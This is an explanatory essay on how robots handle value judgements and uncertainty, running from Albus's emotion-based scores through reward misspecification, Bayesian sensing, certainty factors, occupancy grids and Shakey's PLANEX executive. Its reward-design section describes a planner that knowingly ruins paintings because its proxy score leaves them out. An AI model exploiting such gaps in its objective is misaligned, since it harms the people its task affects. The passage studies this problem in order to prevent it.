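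| RCS-4 (under development in 1994) | Scores the degree of success | Has an explicit score, which a human commander typically supplies in military use | Computes both | People decide |

Albus warned readers not to conclude that anyone had solved the difficult problems his modules represented, and described RCS as a framework that showed where the solutions would have to go. The 1991 paper has many statements labelled "theorem", but he used the word for claims he felt someone could demonstrate, and few of them have proofs. The module is therefore evidence that by 1991 a leading robot engineer thought explicit value judgements were necessary, but not that they made robots work better.

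### Scores and emotions

Albus based the module on emotion. He defined emotions as biological scores that estimate good and bad, and compared the module to the limbic system, a group of brain structures that he thought computed fear, anger, pleasure and other feelings. He defended giving machines emotions, though he knew that many people thought it impossible, dangerous or even wrong. Without value judgements, he argued, a machine has no basis for doing one thing and not another, "even to turn right rather than left", and so can't be intelligent or autonomous.

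The argument is a good reason to give machines scores, but it doesn't show that they need feelings. A planner that steers away from places with a high number will do so whether the programmer calls the number "fear" or "variable 12", so the name is no evidence that the machine is afraid.

The analogy produced engineering ideas of mixed quality, and frustration is one of the better ones. Albus described it as a score that indicates an inability to reach a goal. The score may depend on the goal's priority and on how long the machine has been trying. When it gets high enough, the planner can drop the task and try something else. A robot that keeps pushing a box against a doorframe needs a rule like this, and Nilsson's actor didn't have one.

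Happiness is a worse guide. Albus suggested that a module might compute it like this:

happiness = (*k* × rate of change + 1) × (success − expectation + hope − frustration + love − hate + comfort − fear + joy − despair)

The expression in front means that the module adds *k* times the sum's rate of change to the sum itself. If success and expectation are the only terms and both are steady, a robot that scores 6 for success and expected 8 has a happiness of −2. If it had expected 3, its happiness would be 3. Albus noticed that lowering expectations raises happiness, but he said that it also reduces hope, which may hurt just as much in the short term, so the strategy works only if expectations fall very slowly or are already low.

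Lowering expectations may be reasonable advice for a person, but a planner needs accurate expectations because it uses them to choose between plans. A machine that chose its actions and beliefs to maximise the sum in Albus's formula would benefit from making pessimistic forecasts. Albus offered the formula only as an illustration, not as something planners should maximise. Still, this problem is a good reason to judge outcomes by how good they are and forecasts by how accurate they are.

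He also noted that his machines might share a problem with animals. A machine that learns to repeat rewarding tasks will choose them more often, receive more reward, and then choose them more often still. This could produce "effects like addiction" unless something like boredom or fatigue counteracted it. Nilsson's network has the same kind of feedback, because using a route raises its score.

### Where the values come from

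Albus held that an intelligent system's ultimate goal and its criteria for success come from outside the system. He wrote that natural selection sets them for animals, whose ultimate goal is to pass on their genes, while designers, programmers and operators set them for machines.

This difference weakens the analogy with emotion. An animal's fear of heights evolved over a very long time, as careless animals fell and left fewer offspring, while the penalty for falling in a robot's program may come from one engineer's estimate and a few weeks of testing. Even if both are numbers that steer behaviour, we have much less reason to trust the robot's.

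Albus's model lets a machine learn from experience by changing the weights in its value judgement module, but the signal for strengthening or weakening a connection comes from the value judgement function itself. A robot that already treats falling as bad can learn that wet floors are bad, because falls tend to follow them. It can't learn in the same way that it was wrong about falling, or that it should have cared about a person it fell on. Correcting those judgements requires a signal based on some other standard, which people would also have to supply.

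Albus's overview of RCS describes how a design team would collect this information. The team first describes in detail the system's objectives and what it must do. It interviews experts in the task and writes specifications for normal operation and for recovering from errors. This is a sensible method for a machine shop, where drawings specify part sizes and a schedule gives due dates. It works less well for things that experts take for granted. A machinist may explain how to hold a part without thinking to add that the robot shouldn't swing it through areas where people walk.

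### When the objective leaves something out

A planner can do serious damage even if its predictions are always right. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for each second it takes. The corridor route takes 60 seconds, and a short cut through a room full of wet paintings takes 50. The robot correctly predicts that the short cut will ruin several paintings, but takes it because its score doesn't count damage to paintings. Leaving something out of a score gives it a weight of zero, which is a value judgement even if nobody intended it.

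Better planning can make this worse, because a strong planner searches until it finds the short cut that a weak one may never find. The designer can add a penalty after the first painting is ruined, but that doesn't save the painting or help with hazards in places the designer has never seen.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states the problem formally using a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The true reward function expresses the designer's real preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper assumes that this function is too complex to write down exactly and that the machine doesn't know it, so the machine optimises an approximation of it, called a proxy. The paper also assumes that, given the designer's preferences, the proxy is independent of the machine's environment. That seems fair for a rover bound for unknown ground,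 because the designer can't adjust the proxy to hazards that nobody has found yet.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues gave an early reply to this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They proposed that a machine should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and should take into account the situations that the designer had in mind. In outline, the method uses Bayes' rule:

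P(intended | stated, tests) ∝ P(stated | intended, tests) × P(intended)

"Intended" is the reward function the designer wants, "stated" is the one the designer wrote, and "tests" are the environments the designer wrote it for. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The method assumes that designers usually write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those environments.

Suppose an engineer develops a rover in a test area of sand and gravel. She gives sand a penalty of 1 per metre and gravel a penalty of 3. The test area has no ice, so she never thinks about it, and the program gives ice a penalty of 0. At the mission site, the rover can drive 100 metres over sand or 80 metres over ice. If it takes the penalties literally, it chooses the ice, because that route has a total penalty of 0 and the sand route has a total of 100.

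Inverse reward design separates what the engineer tested from what she didn't. Before looking at the stated costs, let the rover give a probability of 0.5 to gravel really being as bad as 3 and 0.5 to its being much better, at 0.5. If gravel were really that good, she would have seen the rover make pointless detours around it and would probably have changed the number. Say that she would write "3" with probability 0.9 if gravel is bad and 0.1 if it is good. After reading the stated cost, the rover should be 90 percent confident that gravel is bad:

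(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The same calculation applies to ice. The rover begins with a probability of 0.5 that ice is harmless and 0.5 that it carries a penalty of 50 per metre. In a test area without ice, the rover would have behaved the same way in either case, so the engineer was equally likely to write 0 whether or not ice was harmful. The stated penalty is therefore no evidence, and the probabilities stay at 0.5. The penalty for crossing the ice might be 0 or 80 × 50 = 4,000, so a cautious planner will take the sand.

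The idea is attractive because it makes the rover careful where its instructions are least reliable. But the rover has to recognise ice as new, and the method gives no warning if the camera classifies ice as pale sand. The rover also needs a reasonable starting belief about how bad unfamiliar things might be. Almost everything at a new site is unfamiliar in some way, and most of it is harmless, so a rover that avoids everything new may never get anywhere. It could ask a person about the ice, since uncertainty about what people want is one reason for a machine to defer to them.

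The remaining doubt about ice is an example of partial identifiability, which means the evidence fits several reward functions equally well. More driving on sand and gravel wouldn't help choose between them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), which cites the 2017 paper, is about this problem.

One approach from 2026 tries to help people leave less out in the first place. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a process for people who aren't experts. It starts from a description of the task in ordinary language and has three steps:

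1. The person works out the fundamental objectives behind the task, and finds outcomes that the machine can measure for each one. For the delivery robot, "don't damage anything" might become the number of objects that it touches.
2. An algorithm picks a smaller set of these outcomes to serve as the terms of the reward. It uses a diagram of which outcomes cause which, so that a few terms can stand for the rest at the lowest cost.
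3. The person compares possible courses of behaviour and says which is better. Each answer narrows the range of weights that fit the person's preferences, until the range is small enough.

The first step deals with omissions, because people look for objectives before they argue about numbers. It is also where the process is most likely to fail. The reward is a weighted sum of the chosen terms, so if nobody thinks of wet paintings, there is no weight for them to adjust in the third step. People can go back and revise the reward, perhaps after watching the robot, but only if they see the mistake will they be able to fix it in time.

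Other researchers use a program to search for the reward function. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as finding the reward function that leads a learning machine to behave according to an instruction, which might be a sentence or a video. A separate score function compares the machine's behaviour with the instruction, and the program looks for the reward function that leads to the highest score. This can spare the designer from guessing whether the penalty for gravel should be 3 or 4. Whether it protects the paintings depends on the scorer. If the instruction is "deliver the parcel quickly" and the scorer checks only speed, the robot will still take the short cut. A scorer that also deducts points for ruined paintings would prevent this, but it would have to capture what matters better than the instruction does.

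## Confidence in what the sensors report

A penalty for driving off a ledge protects a robot only if the robot knows roughly where it and the ledge are. Shakey's wheel counts became less accurate with every slip. Munson's 1971 paper proposed that some entries in the world model should record the uncertainty of others. One entry might hold the robot's position and another its likely error. A planner that reads both can distinguish a position accurate to an inch from one accurate to a yard.

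Munson gave figures for a robot commanded to roll *x* feet. It travels 0.98*x* feet on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04*x* feet. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the results fall within one standard deviation of the average.

Suppose the robot is told to roll 10 feet ten times in a straight line, and the error in one roll doesn't affect the error in the next. A world model that adds up the commands will put the robot at 100 feet. But each roll covers only 9.8 feet on average, so the robot is more likely to be near 98. Each roll also has a spread of 0.4 feet. Long and short rolls partly cancel out, so the spread of the total is 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26 feet.

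An error entry that tracks only this random spread would put the robot at 100 feet, give or take 1.26. It omits the bias, a steady 2 percent shortfall. After ten rolls, the bias is only slightly larger than the spread, and omitting it may do little harm. After a hundred rolls, the world model will put the robot at 1,000 feet, give or take 4, while the true average is 980. Bias grows in proportion to the distance and random spread only with its square root, so the error entry becomes more misleading the longer the robot drives.

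### A detector and a door

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to change a probability when a new reading comes in. Suppose a robot thinks that a door is closed with probability 0.3. Its detector reports "closed" 90 percent of the time when the door is closed and 20 percent of the time when it is open. The detector now reports "closed", which could have happened in two ways:

- The door is closed and the report is right: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
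- The door is open and the report is wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

P(closed | report) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66

The result is well below 0.9 because the door was probably open to begin with, and the detector gives many false alarms.

The program can add further readings more easily if it works with odds, the probability that the door is closed divided by the probability that it is open. The robot starts with odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A "closed" report is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely from a closed door as from an open one. The program multiplies the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. One "closed" report raises the odds to 1.93, a probability of 0.66. A second raises them to 8.7, a probability of 0.90.

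The second step is correct only if the second report is new evidence. Suppose two programs on the robot each store the same report, and a third program later merges their records. The third program will also arrive at 0.90, but the correct figure is still 0.66 because both records contain the same report.

Taking another reading doesn't always solve this. If glare from a window causes the detector's mistakes and stays the same all afternoon, every reading will give the same answer, so ten reports give no more information than one. A program that treats them as independent will put the chance that the door is open at less than one in a million, when it is about one in three.

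### Four meanings of 0.5

Bayes' rule works on probabilities, but a number between 0 and 1 in a world model need not be a probability. Researchers have used several notations for confidence, and the entry "door closed: 0.5" means something different in each.

| Notation | What "door closed: 0.5" means | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The door is as likely to be closed as not | Assuming that the robot has good evidence for the number |
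| Fuzzy membership | The word "closed" half fits the door | Expecting to get through the door half the time |
| Certainty factor | The evidence has removed half of the earlier doubt that the door is closed | Treating the number as the probability that the door is closed |
| Belief function | Half the weight of evidence points specifically to "closed" | Assuming that the other half points to "open" |

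Munson's half-open door has a fuzzy membership value of 0.5. The robot may have measured the gap to the nearest inch, so looking again won't change that value. Whether the robot fits depends on its width, and it will fit either every time or never. The value can help a program interpret phrases such as "nearly closed", but a planner that multiplies it by a utility, as if it were a probability, will get a meaningless result.

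Certainty factors come from MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. Its designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, needed numbers that doctors could supply. Few doctors think in ratios of probabilities, but many will rate how strongly a symptom supports a diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 10. Dividing the rating by 10 gives a measure of belief, or a measure of disbelief if the symptom counts against the diagnosis. The certainty factor is the total belief minus the total disbelief. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, translated these measures into probabilities. For favourable evidence, his translation amounts to:

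measure of belief = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The measure therefore describes a change in belief, and a program that uses it to rank hypotheses can choose the wrong one. In Adams's example, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The certainty factor is the fraction of the doubt that the evidence removes, so the first hypothesis gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, even though the second is still less probable.

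MYCIN combined two measures of belief, *x* and *y*, with the formula *x* + *y* − *xy*. Adams showed that this follows from probability theory if the two pieces of evidence are independent, but they must be independent in the whole population as well as among people with or without the disease. This is a strong assumption, because two good signs of a disease tend to occur together in people who have it. In his example, a disease affects one person in eleven and one symptom has a measure of belief of 0.7. Any other symptom that supports the diagnosis must then have a measure of at most about 0.04 to avoid a contradiction.

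In the robot's door example, one "closed" report raises the probability that the door is closed from 0.3 to 0.66, which corresponds to a measure of belief of 0.51. Two such reports combine to a measure of 0.76, which converts back to a probability of 0.83. This is below the 0.90 that Bayes' rule gave for the same two independent reports.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* traces the trouble to a conflict between the original definition and the combining formulas, and proposes keeping the formulas and changing the definition. The new certainty factors are likelihood ratios converted to another scale, so combining them is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule. For favourable evidence, one possible conversion is 1 minus 1 divided by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4.5 becomes 0.78, two of these combine to 0.95, and converting back gives 0.90, as it should.

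Adams accepted that MYCIN worked well in practice, and thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. A robot that combines hundreds of readings can tolerate less error in the formula it uses. Shortliffe later moved towards probability. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that belief networks, which rest on probability theory, overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

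Before that, he had considered another alternative. Gordon and Shortliffe's *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* turned to a theory that Arthur Dempster developed in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976. It divides one unit of "mass" among sets of possibilities. Suppose a door detector works 60 percent of the time and otherwise produces a meaningless report. When it reports "closed", a mass of 0.6 goes to "closed" and 0.4 goes to "closed or open". The belief that the door is closed is 0.6, the mass assigned to "closed" alone. The plausibility is 1, because all of the mass is compatible with a closed door. For "open", the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.4.

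This notation can express ignorance. If a robot knows nothing about a door, "closed" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. If it knows that exactly half of such doors are closed, both numbers are 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 can't distinguish the two cases.

A range of probabilities can leave the robot unable to decide how to act. In the earlier bridge example, crossing was better than the detour only if the probability that the bridge would hold was above about 0.93. If the belief that it will hold is 0.6 and the plausibility is 1, the probability could be above or below that threshold, so the designer has to add a rule for choosing within the range.

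Dempster's rule for combining reports can also hide a conflict. Suppose one detector puts a mass of 0.99 on a person blocking the corridor and 0.01 on a box, while another puts 0.99 on a cart and 0.01 on a box. The rule discards every contradictory combination and scales up the rest, so the box gets a mass of 1. Like Bayes' rule, it also gives a wrong result if a program counts the same report twice, which would raise the 0.6 for the closed door to 0.84.

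### Mapping a room with sonar

Robotics came to rely on probability partly through mapmaking. In the early 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began using a cheap sonar unit that Polaroid had developed for focusing cameras. It measured distance to within about 1 percent, but its beam was 30 degrees wide. At 20 feet the beam was nearly 11 feet across, so a robot could tell an object's distance but not its exact direction. Carnegie Mellon's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* explains that the researchers got around this by mapping locations instead of objects.

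Moravec and Elfes (1984), in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, divided the floor into a grid and gave each cell two numbers from 0 to 1, one for confidence that the cell was empty and one for confidence that it was occupied. Both started at 0, for "unknown". A reading of 10 feet is evidence that the space inside the beam is empty up to that distance, and that something lies somewhere along the arc where the beam ends. Their program worked like this:

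1. It discards readings near the sensor's maximum range, because these often come from sound glancing off a surface. It averages repeated readings from the same spot.
2. It works out how confident to be that each cell inside the beam is empty. The number is highest near the sensor and along the centre of the beam. For a reading of 10 feet, a cell 5 feet away and 7.5 degrees off centre gets about 0.59.
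3. It combines this with earlier readings by the formula *x* + *y* − *xy*. Another reading of 0.59 from a different position raises the cell to 0.83.
4. It spreads the evidence for an object along the arc, and reduces it wherever other readings indicate empty space. Suppose the arc covers four cells equally, and two of them have an emptiness of 0.8. After the program scales the numbers to add up to 1, those two cells get 0.08 each and the others get 0.42 each.
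5. It combines the results with earlier evidence of objects by the same formula, and labels each cell according to whichever of its two numbers is larger.

The fourth step narrows down the positions of objects. A single reading shows only that a chair leg is somewhere along an arc, but readings from other angles rule out most of that arc. With a few hundred readings and less than a second of computing, the program could map a thousand square feet with errors of under a foot. It guided a robot called Neptune the length of a cluttered laboratory.

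The combining formula is the same as MYCIN's. It never lowers a cell's emptiness number, and repeated readings push the number towards 1 even if they all share a mistake. If someone puts a chair in a cell that the robot has long marked empty, the new evidence has to outweigh all the old readings.

In *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots*, Moravec later called these formulas "ad hoc" and replaced them with Bayes' rule. Each cell then needs only one number, the probability that something occupies it. He stored this as the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition. In the door example, each independent "closed" report adds about 1.5 to the total. This scale cannot represent probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, but Moravec thought such values were probably a mistake in any notation, because no later reading could change them.

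Moravec's preliminary results with Bayes' rule were "at least as good" as the old ones, so better maps weren't yet a strong reason to switch. The clearer benefit was that the new method made its assumptions explicit. For instance, a program that combines separate maps of the same room has to assume that their readings are independent, which Moravec described as a strong assumption. Two readings might each indicate on their own that a cell is occupied, but together support a different explanation.

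The new method also includes two error rates for the sensor, the chance that it registers an empty cell as occupied and the chance that it misses an occupied cell. If both are 0.5, a reading leaves the map unchanged. Moravec proposed that a robot could learn these rates by comparing individual readings with finished maps. But the maps are made from the same readings, so if the sonar misses a glass wall from every position, the map will omit the wall too, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

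Learning can still help a lot with a poor sensor. Moravec's book *Robot* (1998) includes a 1990 map of a hallway whose walls reflected sound like mirrors. More than half of the robot's 624 sonar ranges were too long or missing, but the map came out well because a learning process had adjusted the sensor model to that kind of environment. A robot using the same model in a carpeted office might do worse.

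The grid described so far depends on the robot knowing where it was when it took each reading. Moravec dealt with errors in the robot's motion by blurring the old map a little after every move. The robot's present position stays sharp, and evidence from earlier positions gradually spreads out until it fades into the background.

### Tracking where the robot is

Blurring makes old evidence weaker but doesn't record how far off the robot might be, or in which direction. Earlier methods, including some by Rodney Brooks, tracked worst-case limits instead. Suppose each of Munson's 10-foot rolls can be off by at most 1 foot either way. After ten rolls, the worst-case limit is 10 feet either way, but the robot would be that far off only if every roll erred by the full foot in the same direction. The equivalent probabilistic limit is about 3 feet. In *On the Representation and Estimation of Spatial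 Uncertainty*, Smith and Cheeseman (1986) also objected that it was unclear whether an error outside the worst-case limits was impossible or merely unlikely.

Their own method uses two operations. "Compounding" handles a chain of moves. In one dimension, it adds the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. Each of Munson's rolls has a variance of 0.4² = 0.16, so ten have a variance of 1.6, which is the spread of 1.26 feet from before. "Merging" combines independent estimates of the same position by a weighted average that gives the more precise estimate more weight:

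merged variance = *V*₁*V*₂ / (*V*₁ + *V*₂)

Suppose the wheel counts put the robot at 100 feet, with a variance of 1.6. The robot then spots a landmark and uses it to calculate its position as 98 feet, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). The merged estimate is 98.3 feet, with a standard deviation of 0.46. One sighting has removed most of the bias, even though the error entry didn't allow for any.

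On a real floor, the robot also needs to know its heading. If the heading is off by 5 degrees, the robot will be almost 9 feet to one side after rolling 100 feet. Smith and Cheeseman therefore kept a table of the variances of the robot's two coordinates and its heading, along with their covariances, which measure how the errors vary together. A program can compute this table before the robot moves, so it can estimate whether the robot will still know its position well enough to get through a doorway.

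Smith and Cheeseman tested their formulas against a simulation that calculated the robot's position many times with random errors. The formulas' averages and spreads were usually within 1 percent of the simulation's, unless the heading errors had a standard deviation of more than about 6 degrees. Beyond that, the simulated positions formed a crescent, while the method assumed an ellipse. The test was a good check on the mathematics, but not on whether real wheels behave like the model, because the simulation also drew its errors from bell curves.

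### How a position estimate becomes overconfident

The merging formula assumes that the estimates are independent, and a robot that makes its own map can easily violate this assumption. Suppose it rolls 10 feet with a standard deviation of 0.4, then measures a box 5 feet ahead with a standard deviation of 0.1. It records the box at 15 feet. A moment later it measures the box again, treats the recorded position as a landmark, and merges the result with its wheel count. The formula reduces the robot's stated error from 0.4 to 0.29 feet. But the second measurement adds no information about the robot's position, because the robot used that position to place the box. Repeating the process keeps shrinking the stated error without reducing the real one.

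Smith, Self and Cheeseman (2013) dealt with this in *Estimating Uncertain Spatial Relationships in Robotics*, first written in 1986, by storing the links between errors. Their "stochastic map" holds an estimated position for every object, the uncertainty of each estimate, and the covariances, which measure how far the errors in two positions vary together. In the example, the robot and the box share the error from the roll. The program uses the covariance to treat a second look at the box as evidence about the distance between the robot and the box, but not about where the robot is, so the stated error stays at 0.4.

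The same links let a good reading improve several estimates at once. If a sighting of a surveyed landmark now places the robot at 9.8 feet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 feet, the program moves its estimates of both the robot's and the box's positions back by about 0.2 feet. The stated error in the box's position drops from 0.41 to 0.14 feet, even though the robot has not observed the box again.

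Covariances don't help with a bias that nobody has included in the model. Both methods assume that errors average out to zero, and Smith and Cheeseman assumed that someone would remove any systematic error beforehand. If nobody does, an overconfident robot may reject the evidence that would correct it. Smith and Cheeseman recommended that a robot compare each new observation with its current estimate and disregard very improbable ones as likely sensor faults. This works well when a camera has picked out the wrong object. But after a hundred of Munson's rolls, the robot estimates that it is at 1,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 4 feet. An accurate landmark sighting puts it at 980 feet, which is five standard deviations away, so the robot rejects the correct reading.

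A designer could avoid this by adding the 2 percent shortfall to the world model as a separate uncertain entry, much as Munson had suggested for positions. Smith and Cheeseman were looking into something similar, and hoped a robot could use the results of its estimates to revise its model of its own errors. The robot's initial uncertainty about its wheels would have to be large enough for it to accept the first few landmarks.

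## Confidence that a plan will work

Landmarks and covariances make a robot more confident about the present state of the world, but a robot that knows exactly where it is can still drop what it is carrying. Better position estimates therefore improve a plan's chance of working only up to a point. Suppose a robot is 95 percent confident that a glass is where its world model puts it. Its grip holds four times out of five if the glass is there and always fails if it isn't, so the grasp succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A perfect camera would raise this only to 0.8, because the remaining failures come from smooth glass and weak fingers.

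The second Shakey had numbers for its uncertainty about where it was, but not for whether a plan would work. Raphael, Duda and colleagues, in *Research and Applications*, their report to NASA for the year to October 1971, list what the robot's world model contained at the start of an experiment. It included the robot's position, with a probable error of 0.1 feet in each direction, and its heading, with a probable error of 1 degree. The routines that moved the robot across the floor used these error figures, but the planner didn't. None of the conditions it checked before choosing an action included an error, and it had no estimate of how likely a push was to succeed.

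### What an action might lead to

Munson's 1971 paper distinguished three kinds of operator, which is the planner's description of an action. For pushing a box to a doorway, they would look like this:

- **One outcome:** the box ends up at the doorway.
- **Several outcomes:** the box ends up at the doorway, or it turns sideways and gets stuck.
- **Several outcomes with likelihoods:** the box ends up at the doorway with probability 0.9, or gets stuck with probability 0.1.

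If a planner's model gives each action only one outcome, planning is fairly simple, but the planner can't prepare for a stuck box because the model doesn't include that outcome. If the model lists several possible outcomes, the planner can add a branch for a stuck box. It still can't distinguish common mishaps from rare ones, so it may spend as much effort preparing for a meteorite strike as for a slipping wheel. Likelihoods solve that problem if someone can supply them, but a likelihood of 0.9 from tests with a light box on clean tiles may be wrong for a heavy box on carpet.

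Shakey's planner, STRIPS, uses operators that each have one outcome. An operator has a list of preconditions, a list of statements to add to the world model and a list of statements to delete. The operator for blocking a doorway with a box requires that the robot and the box are in the same room, the box is pushable and the doorway is clear. When STRIPS applies this operator, it adds "the doorway is blocked" to the model and deletes the old positions of the robot and the box. STRIPS searches for a sequence of operators that makes the goal true in the model.

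Munson monitored plans with monitor formulas, logical statements that should be true at a certain point if the plan is on course, such as "the box is next to the doorway" after a push. He sorted executives into classes from A to H by what kind of plan they accept and how they check it. A class A executive runs the plan without checking its progress, which is roughly how the first Shakey attempted the ramp task. A class H executive checks each step and accepts plans that include likelihoods and are incomplete, meaning they leave some situations to be dealt with when they arise. PLANEX, the second Shakey's executive, falls between the two because the plans it received had no likelihoods.

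### Five steps and a second try

Checking is most useful when the robot can try again. If a plan has five independent steps and each works with probability 0.9, the whole plan works with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Allowing one retry per step raises each step's probability to 0.99, as in the earlier example of picking up a block, and the whole plan's to 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

That improvement requires the robot to notice every failure, the failure to do no harm, and the second attempt to be as likely to work as the first. This is how the result changes when those conditions don't hold:

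| What happens after a failed first attempt | Chance that one step works | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't try again | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The robot always tries again, and the retry works 90 percent of the time | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| As above, but the robot notices only 70 percent of failures | 0.963 | 0.83 |
| As above, but it notices them all and a quarter do damage that rules out a retry | 0.968 | 0.85 |
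| As above, but failures do no damage and the retry works only half the time | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| All three problems at once | 0.926 | 0.68 |

When all three problems are present, retries add only 9 percentage points to the blind robot's chances. A designer who quotes 0.95 is making three claims about the robot and its surroundings, any of which may be false.

The figure of 0.59 also depends on the steps failing independently. If a single cause, such as a flat battery, is behind every failure, the steps all work or all fail together, and the plan works with probability 0.9. If no two steps fail on the same run, it works with probability 0.5. Knowing that each step works nine times out of ten isn't enough to tell which of these probabilities is right.

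Where the conditions do hold, checking can replace much of the prediction. Suppose a robot has to get through three stiff doors in a corridor, and an engineer isn't sure whether each door opens at the first push 85 percent of the time or 95 percent. If the robot gets one push per door, its chance of getting through all three is 0.61 in the first case and 0.86 in the second. With one retry per door, the chances rise to 0.93 and 0.99, so the engineer probably doesn't need to measure the doors more precisely.

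Retries can also change which plan is best. Suppose a robot can reach its goal either through three doors, each of which opens 90 percent of the time, or down an icy ramp, where it gets down safely 80 percent of the time and otherwise slides off for good. Without retries, the route through the doors has a 0.73 chance of success, so the ramp is better. With one retry at each door, that chance rises to 0.97 and the doors are better. A planner that doesn't account for the executive's ability to recover will still send the robot down the ramp. The planner therefore needs information about which failures the executive can correct, as well as how often each action fails.

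Checking can't replace prediction on the ramp itself, because the robot can't undo a slide. It also doesn't help with failures the robot can't sense, such as a hairline crack in a part it has just put down too hard. In both cases, the robot has to judge whether to go ahead before it acts.

### How Shakey tested the rest of a plan

A simple executive would check only whether the next action is possible. PLANEX did something better, and one of the SRI group's experiments is a good way to see how. The experimenter told Shakey to block a certain doorway of the "clock room" with box 2. Shakey was two rooms away, so STRIPS produced this plan:

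1. Go to the door of the middle room.
2. Go through it.
3. Go to the door of the clock room.
4. Go through it.
5. Push the box in front of the doorway to be blocked.

To make the plan, STRIPS had to prove that the preconditions of each step would be true when the robot reached it. It recorded the facts that each proof used and which earlier step, if any, would make each fact true. SRI stored this record as a triangular table, from which PLANEX could work out a "kernel" for each step, the set of facts that must already be true for that step and all the later ones to work.

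The kernel for step 3, for example, includes the facts that the robot is in the middle room, that the door to the clock room is clear, and that the box is in the clock room and can be pushed. It doesn't include the robot being in the clock room, because the robot will move there in step 4.

After every action, PLANEX looked for the latest step whose kernel was true in the world model, and carried out that step. This was usually the next step in the plan. If the robot had stopped short of a door, it was an earlier step, so the robot tried again. If luck had made some steps unnecessary, PLANEX skipped them, and if the goal was already true, it stopped. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

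Because a kernel covers all the remaining steps, PLANEX could give up on a plan before reaching the part that would fail. If the model showed that someone had taken box 2 out of the clock room, every kernel would be false, even though the robot could still go through the next door. Using kernels also saved work, because the world model began with 170 statements and PLANEX had to check only those that the rest of the plan depended on.

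In the experiment, the researchers put an extra box in front of the door between the middle room and the clock room. Shakey took a picture, found its path blocked, worked out the new box's size and position, and named it BOX3. PLANEX could not continue with step 3. But STRIPS had written the plan with blanks for the rooms and doors, so PLANEX looked for another way to fill them in. It found a route that went through the computer room and entered the clock room by the doorway Shakey was supposed to block. Shakey went in that way and then pushed box 2 in front of the doorway. The 1971 report describes the experiment as something the group planned to do, and Nilsson later confirmed that they had carried it out and filmed it.

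Most of the method's weaknesses come from treating statements as either true or false. When Shakey found BOX3, it also recorded that the box was pushable, an assumption the researchers called perhaps optimistic. The next task was to clear the door by moving BOX3. Nothing marked the assumption as a guess, so STRIPS could use it in a proof just as it used the measured position of a wall.

PLANEX also chose the possible step nearest the goal, which isn't always the one most likely to lead there. If the robot were next to a door that jams half the time, with a good door across the room, PLANEX would try the near door, because that step is further along in the plan. This is reasonable if a jam wastes only a minute. If the robot can get stuck in the doorway, it would do better to cross the room, even if that adds a step. When each of the two steps works only nine times in ten, the robot still gets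 through 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 50% for the near door. PLANEX couldn't make this comparison because it had no information about how likely each step was to work or how bad a failure would be.

The kernels came from the one proof that STRIPS happened to find. A plan might still work for other reasons, but PLANEX had no information about them, so it could reject a plan that would have worked.

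### How many times to try

Below PLANEX, Shakey had a layer of ready-made routines for actions such as going through a doorway or pushing an object. When a routine failed, it updated the world model with any new information instead of sending an error message to the program that had called it. The calling program checked the model before its next move. The designers expected the model to be wrong fairly often, but also expected that acting on a wrong model would tend to expose the mistake, for instance when the robot bumped into something.

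If a routine failed without changing anything in the model, the calling program would face the same situation as before and call the same routine again, perhaps forever. The designers thought the most satisfying solution would be a monitor with access to the full state of the system that could determine whether the robot was getting closer to its goal. They planned to start with a counter. A routine that had already tried an action once or twice and was about to try it again would stop, on the assumption that it was making no progress. The designers admitted that a count might be a very poor measure of progress.

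Giving up after a fixed number of failures works well when each failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. Suppose one door in ten is locked, and each push opens an unlocked door 90 percent of the time. After one failed push, the probability that the door is locked rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. After two, it is about 0.92, and a third push has less than an 8 percent chance of working. A robot that only counts failures stops at about the right time without calculating these probabilities. The rule would be wrong for a task where the third attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, such as throwing a ball at a target.

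### Paying for reliability

A robot often has several programs that could do the same job, and the more reliable ones tend to need more computing. George Saridis and his student Pedro Lima, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed a way to choose between them. Their paper *Measuring Complexity of Intelligent Machines* defines an algorithm's reliability as the probability that its error stays within a set limit. Its use of resources might be measured by computing time, memory, or the number of pictures a camera has to take. A person gives the machine a command and a required reliability, and the machine picks the option that meets that requirement with the fewest resources.

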